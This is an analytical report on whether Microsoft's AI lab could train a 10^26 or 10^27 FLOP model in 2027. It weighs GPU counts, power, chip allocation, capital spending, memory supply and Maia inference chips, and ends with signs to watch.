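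Artificial Analysis also lists the models that give the best results for a given cost per task, a measure on which a lab with efficient methods ought to do well. All of them come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so either Artificial Analysis had not tested MAI's latest models or a rival's model did at least as well for the same cost. MAI-Base-2 could still join the list, but in mid-October its later training was still under way and Microsoft had given no release date.

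## What a larger run in 2027 would need and what could hold it back

At the speed MAI has already achieved, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 GB200s, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 286,000. The smaller run would use about four times as much compute as MAI-Base-2 and would match what Suleyman says OpenAI used for the base model of GPT-5.6. The larger run would use twice the compute estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model, so it is closer to what "the very largest scale" might mean by the end of 2027.

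### The calculation

MAI-Base-2's run averaged 18 percent of the GB200's 2,500-teraFLOPS peak, or 450 useful teraFLOPS per GPU. Ninety days contain 7.78 million seconds:

One GPU in 90 days: 450 × 10^12 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 GPUs

10^27 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 286,000 GPUs

With 72 GPUs and 120 kilowatts per rack, the two runs would draw about 48 and 476 megawatts, not counting cooling. With MAI's usual spares in each rack, the totals would rise to about 54 and 536 megawatts.

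The number of chips needed depends heavily on how long MAI lets the run take and how efficiently it uses them. The table gives the number of GB200s needed for a 10^26 FLOP run, and a 10^27 FLOP run would need ten times as many.

| Length of the run | Average of 15% of peak | 18% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 69,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 |
| 90 days | 34,000 | 29,000 | 17,000 |
| 120 days | 26,000 | 21,000 | 13,000 |

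For the larger run, 18 percent is probably too optimistic. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 286,000 GPUs would have a failure about once every ten minutes. If MAI lost 15 minutes to each failure, as estimated for MAI-Base-1, the run would make no meaningful progress. MAI would have to recover much faster, or let the other racks keep training while one is down. With 29,000 GPUs and the same assumptions, MAI would lose about 15 percent of its training time, a significant but manageable amount.

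A larger run would need fewer chips if it used Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs. Nvidia's preliminary specifications list about 4,000 teraFLOPS per GPU in 16 bits and 17,500 in 8 bits. The table below assumes 200 kilowatts for a rack of 72, since Rubin racks draw much more power than current ones. The last column also assumes that MAI does two-thirds of its arithmetic in 8 bits and gets the same share of the combined peak as it did for MAI-Base-1.

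| 90-day run | GB200 | Rubin, judged by 16-bit speed | Rubin, with MAI's mix of 8 and 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 GPUs, 48 MW | 18,000 GPUs, 50 MW | 13,000 GPUs, 36 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 286,000 GPUs, 476 MW | 179,000 GPUs, 496 MW | 130,000 GPUs, 361 MW |

At 16-bit precision, Rubin reduces the number of chips needed but not the electricity. The electricity saving comes from 8-bit arithmetic, and MAI might not get all of it because the network and memory would also have to keep up with the faster calculations.

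### MAI-Base-3

MAI had begun preparing its next base model, MAI-Base-3, by October 2026. Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced the model's size, a cluster for it or a date.

If MAI-Base-3 is as big a step up as MAI-Base-2 was, it will take 3.8 times as much computing, or about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would need about 61,000 GB200s for 38 days or 26,000 for 90 days. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take nearly three such steps from MAI-Base-2. MAI announced its last two base models four and a half months apart. At that pace, it would finish a pre-training run of that size around November 2027, which would leave hardly any time to turn the model into a product that year.

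Microsoft's management may not want a run that large. On the October 2026 earnings call, Nadella told investors he aimed to match the leaders three to six months after them, at a much lower training cost, according to *微软财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript from 东方财富网. He also listed reasoning, coding and security models that MAI will build on MAI-Base-2. Their later training will need chips while MAI prepares MAI-Base-3.

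### Who gets the chips

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, has told investors for more than a year that the company has too few chips to meet demand. On an earnings call in October 2025, she said that Azure was giving priority to Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and security products, Converge Digest reports. On the same call, Nadella defended research spending, saying "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability" because it would set Microsoft apart in the long run (CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

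Microsoft runs its data centers in a way that Nadella calls "fungible", meaning that the same chips can serve a customer one month and a research team the next. In October 2026 he told investors that Microsoft moves capacity to wherever it is most valuable, giving as examples general computing, data services, Copilot and Foundry (a service for building applications on AI models). This flexibility could help MAI, because no contract or technical obstacle would keep it from getting a large share of the capacity. But a big pre-training run needs tens of thousands of neighboring GPUs for weeks without interruption, and Microsoft would have to keep them on that run even if a customer offered a good price for them.

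Customers offer good prices for computing power. On the July 2026 call, Hood described the shortage as "a relatively extreme moment" (transcript published by Microsoft, 2026). Three months later she said that engineers had got more work out of the existing chips and directed the freed capacity to Foundry, and that demand still exceeded supply (凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026)). Azure's revenue for the quarter was $33.2 billion, 48 percent more than a year earlier (Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026)).

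Microsoft has also promised customers a lot of future capacity. It reported a $677 billion backlog of signed commercial contracts in its *FY27 Q1* results, including OpenAI's Azure commitment and ordinary software subscriptions. Hood said in July, when the backlog was almost the same, that about 30 percent would become revenue within a year. Microsoft therefore has to deliver about $200 billion of services by mid-2027, and it can't put off those customers to make room for a training run.

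Hood hasn't said what share of the chips MAI gets. In her forecasts, she names "R&D compute capacity" as a main reason operating expenses are growing, so those expenses include at least part of the cost of training. For July to September 2026 she forecast operating expenses of about $16.8 billion, an increase of 7 to 8 percent, or around $1.2 billion. For the full fiscal year, which ends in June 2027, she expected growth in the mid to high single digits.

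Renting enough GPUs for a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost roughly $2 to 4 billion, based on the prices that Epoch AI and Magic use. If Microsoft charged its own lab similar prices, a single 90-day run would add more to a quarter's operating expenses than the entire increase Hood forecast. The internal cost is surely lower, since Microsoft doesn't pay itself a profit margin, and it could be saving money elsewhere (it had 2 percent fewer employees than a year earlier). Still, Hood's forecast suggests Microsoft isn't planning a run of 10^27 FLOP before July 2027. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost a tenth as much and could easily fit within the forecast.

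### Power and finished buildings

Microsoft is adding electrical capacity quickly enough for either run and expects to roughly double its total in two years. Not counting power for cooling, the run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 5 percent of the gigawatt Microsoft added between April and June 2026, and the run of 10^27 FLOP would use more than half.

But that gigawatt is spread over many places. Microsoft opened 31 data centers on five continents in that quarter and 24 in the next. MAI wants all of a run's GPUs at one site, and far more sites could hold 29,000 GB200s than 286,000. By Epoch AI's estimates, only Fairwater Atlanta could already hold 286,000, and Wisconsin could once its second building opens.

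Spending more in 2027 would add little data center space that year, because a large data center takes about two years to build. Microsoft was already short of capacity in October 2025, when it should have been building for 2027. "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," Hood said that month (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). The company has since started using GPUs sooner after they arrive. In its largest regions, it cut that delay by nearly half in the year to June 2026, and by about another 20 percent in the following quarter.

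Rented capacity is the weak point. From July to September, Microsoft spent less than it had forecast, which Hood attributed to suppliers delaying some computing capacity until the second half of Microsoft's fiscal year, January to June 2027. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relays reports from Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds. One such supplier, IREN, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue into 2027. These delays come on top of the canceled cluster in Loughton.

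Even if none of the late chips are for MAI, the delay can leave MAI with fewer chips, because work that Microsoft could have moved to rented chips stays on Microsoft's own chips. A delay of a few months matters because a model for 2027 has to start training by about the middle of that year.

### Chips and memory

Microsoft can order chips much later than buildings. Hood told investors in July that GPUs and CPUs (general-purpose processors) make up most of the spending and have relatively short lead times.

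Those orders are growing, but so are prices. Capital spending rose from $41 billion in April to June 2026 to $45.2 billion in July to September. The share for short-lived equipment, mainly CPUs and GPUs, rose from about two-thirds to three-quarters, which implies an increase of about 24 percent, from about $27 billion to $34 billion. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Hood's figure includes higher costs for memory and storage. The amount of equipment Microsoft bought therefore grew by less than 24 percent, and Hood didn't say how much less.

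Microsoft forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the last quarter of 2026 and about $170 billion for the whole year, down from the $175 billion it expected in July. The July figure was already lower than an earlier one because Microsoft began to treat more of its data center leases as operating leases, which don't count as capital spending. A falling total is therefore not good evidence that Microsoft is building less.

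The memory shortage affects every option. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers next to the processor. A GB200 has 192 gigabytes per GPU, according to Suleyman, and a Rubin has 288. Based on 16-bit speed, the run of 10^27 FLOP would need 55 million gigabytes on GB200s and 51 million on Rubins. Switching to Rubin would save MAI more than a third of the GPUs but only about 6 percent of the memory.

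Microsoft had deployed its first Rubin GPUs by October 2026, but MAI might not be able to train on them in time. MAI had a working GB200 cluster in November 2025, and seven months later, in June 2026, it released the first model it is known to have trained on one. At the same pace, MAI would need a large Rubin cluster running by about May 2027 to finish a model that year. Some of the first Rubin racks could also be faulty, as happened with MAI's first GB200s and GB300s. GB200s and GB300s are the safer choice for 2027. Microsoft already has far more of them than either run requires, but they are already in use.

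### Investors' patience

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, among other things. Microsoft had done better than most a few days earlier, when its stock rose about 3 percent after its results. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest spenders.

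Microsoft can also pay for its plans out of its own income. From April to June, its operations brought in $55.4 billion in cash, and $19.6 billion was left after capital spending. Hood expects Microsoft to have cash left over for the full fiscal year too. A run costing a few hundred million dollars would be small compared with these sums, so the danger to MAI is a cut in Microsoft's total chip orders.

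In July, an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Nadella replied that everyone was reading a book about 1873, the year a railroad boom ended in a financial panic. Hood said that if demand changes, "you just slow down" the purchases of CPUs and GPUs, and Microsoft can also delay or stagger construction.

The effect of a slowdown on MAI would depend on its cause. If customers bought less, Microsoft would have spare chips it had already paid for, and lending them to MAI would cost it almost nothing. A collapse in demand for AI could therefore give MAI its largest cluster. The effect would be strongest if the big labs cut back, since they accounted for a little over a tenth of Microsoft's $214 billion in annual cloud revenue. But if customers kept buying and nervous shareholders got Microsoft to spend less, MAI would be competing with paying customers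 for fewer new chips. Demand still exceeded supply in October, so the second case was the more immediate risk.

### What Microsoft's Maia chips can do

Microsoft designed its two latest AI chips, Maia 200 and Maia 300, for inference and has not announced any large training run on them. They could still help MAI by taking over work that now occupies Nvidia chips.

Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 and has been using it to run both OpenAI's and MAI's models. It makes several claims about the chip's efficiency:

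| Claim for Maia 200 | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 30% better performance per dollar | The latest other hardware in Microsoft's data centers |
| 1.4 times the performance per watt with MAI's models | Tested against the GB200 |
| Up to 1.7 times the tokens per watt in Teams and Copilot | Not stated in the transcript of the October call |

These gains can't simply be multiplied. According to Microsoft AI's transcript, Suleyman told developers in June that the 1.4-fold improvement came "on top of" the 30 percent, but one is measured per watt and the other per dollar. The 1.7 figure could even be an improvement over Maia 200's own earlier performance.

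Maia 300, which Microsoft presented on 12 October 2026, is the more important chip for 2027. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it has as much memory as Rubin but about 20 percent less memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory. Microsoft compensates by keeping more data inside the processor and using compact number formats, some with only 4 bits. Microsoft will put 96 chips in a rack and connect up to 12,288 in a group, and it expects a rack to produce about seven times as many tokens as a system with Maia 200. Maia 300 makes Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia but not on memory manufacturers, because it uses the same kind of high-bandwidth memory as Rubin.

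InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft will deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main inference system for its own products. Microsoft says that Maia 300 processes 40 percent more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". If that is right, about 380 megawatts of Maia chips, less than a fifth of two gigawatts, could handle as much inference as 536 megawatts of GPU racks, which is the GPU capacity MAI would need for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

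Practitioners have questioned the tokens-per-watt claim, according to InfoQ. It should be treated with care because tokens per watt depend on the model, the length of the text, the precision and how quickly each user expects an answer. Serving many requests together can raise a chip's tokens per watt while making each user wait longer. Microsoft also doesn't name the GPU system it compared against, and beating a GB200 would mean much less in 2027 than beating a Rubin.

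Even if the claim is true, many of the freed GPUs would be in ordinary Azure clusters, which are too small for a large training run. Maia would help MAI most if it replaced GPUs at Fairwater that now run Copilot or OpenAI's models. Even then, Microsoft could rent out all the freed GPUs instead of using them for training.

Maia might also be able to generate the attempts for MAI's reinforcement learning, the task that occupied most of the GPUs in MAI's largest job. But MAI ran that job in 16 bits to try to avoid numerical differences, and using a different kind of chip with 4-bit formats would add to them.

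### Signs to watch in 2027

When MAI-Base-3, or a later base model, starts training will be more informative than any statement about strategy. A 90-day run followed by three months of later training has to begin by early July to produce a model by the end of December. Three months may be too short for the later training. MAI finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in September 2026, but when it released seven models on 17 November, the product menu above Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model.

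If MAI publishes the next model's active parameter and token counts, anyone can check the size of the run by multiplying the parameters in billions by the tokens in trillions. The product is 4,000 for MAI-Base-2 and would be about 17,000 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, such as one with 170 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens.

| Sign | On course | Off course |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model based on MAI-Base-2 | Out by early spring, a few months behind the best | Not out by summer |
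| Start of the next large run | By early July | Autumn or later |
| Active parameters (billions) × tokens (trillions) | About 17,000 or more | Below 10,000 |
| GPUs in the run | 30,000 or more at one site | Still about 16,000 |
| Rented capacity delayed from 2026 | Running by June | Hood reports new delays |
| Operating expenses | Rise faster than forecast because of research computing | Rise as forecast, with no mention of it |
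| Maia 300 | Running much of Copilot by mid-2027 | Small numbers, or a later date |

Microsoft reports its results every three months, so the rows on rented capacity and expenses will have data first, starting in late January. They are the weakest evidence, because Microsoft could receive every chip on time and still rent them all to customers. A statement that MAI is pre-training at Fairwater would be much stronger evidence. Record capital spending or another jump in Azure's revenue would be little evidence for or against a larger run, and fast Azure growth could even mean that customers got the chips MAI was waiting for.
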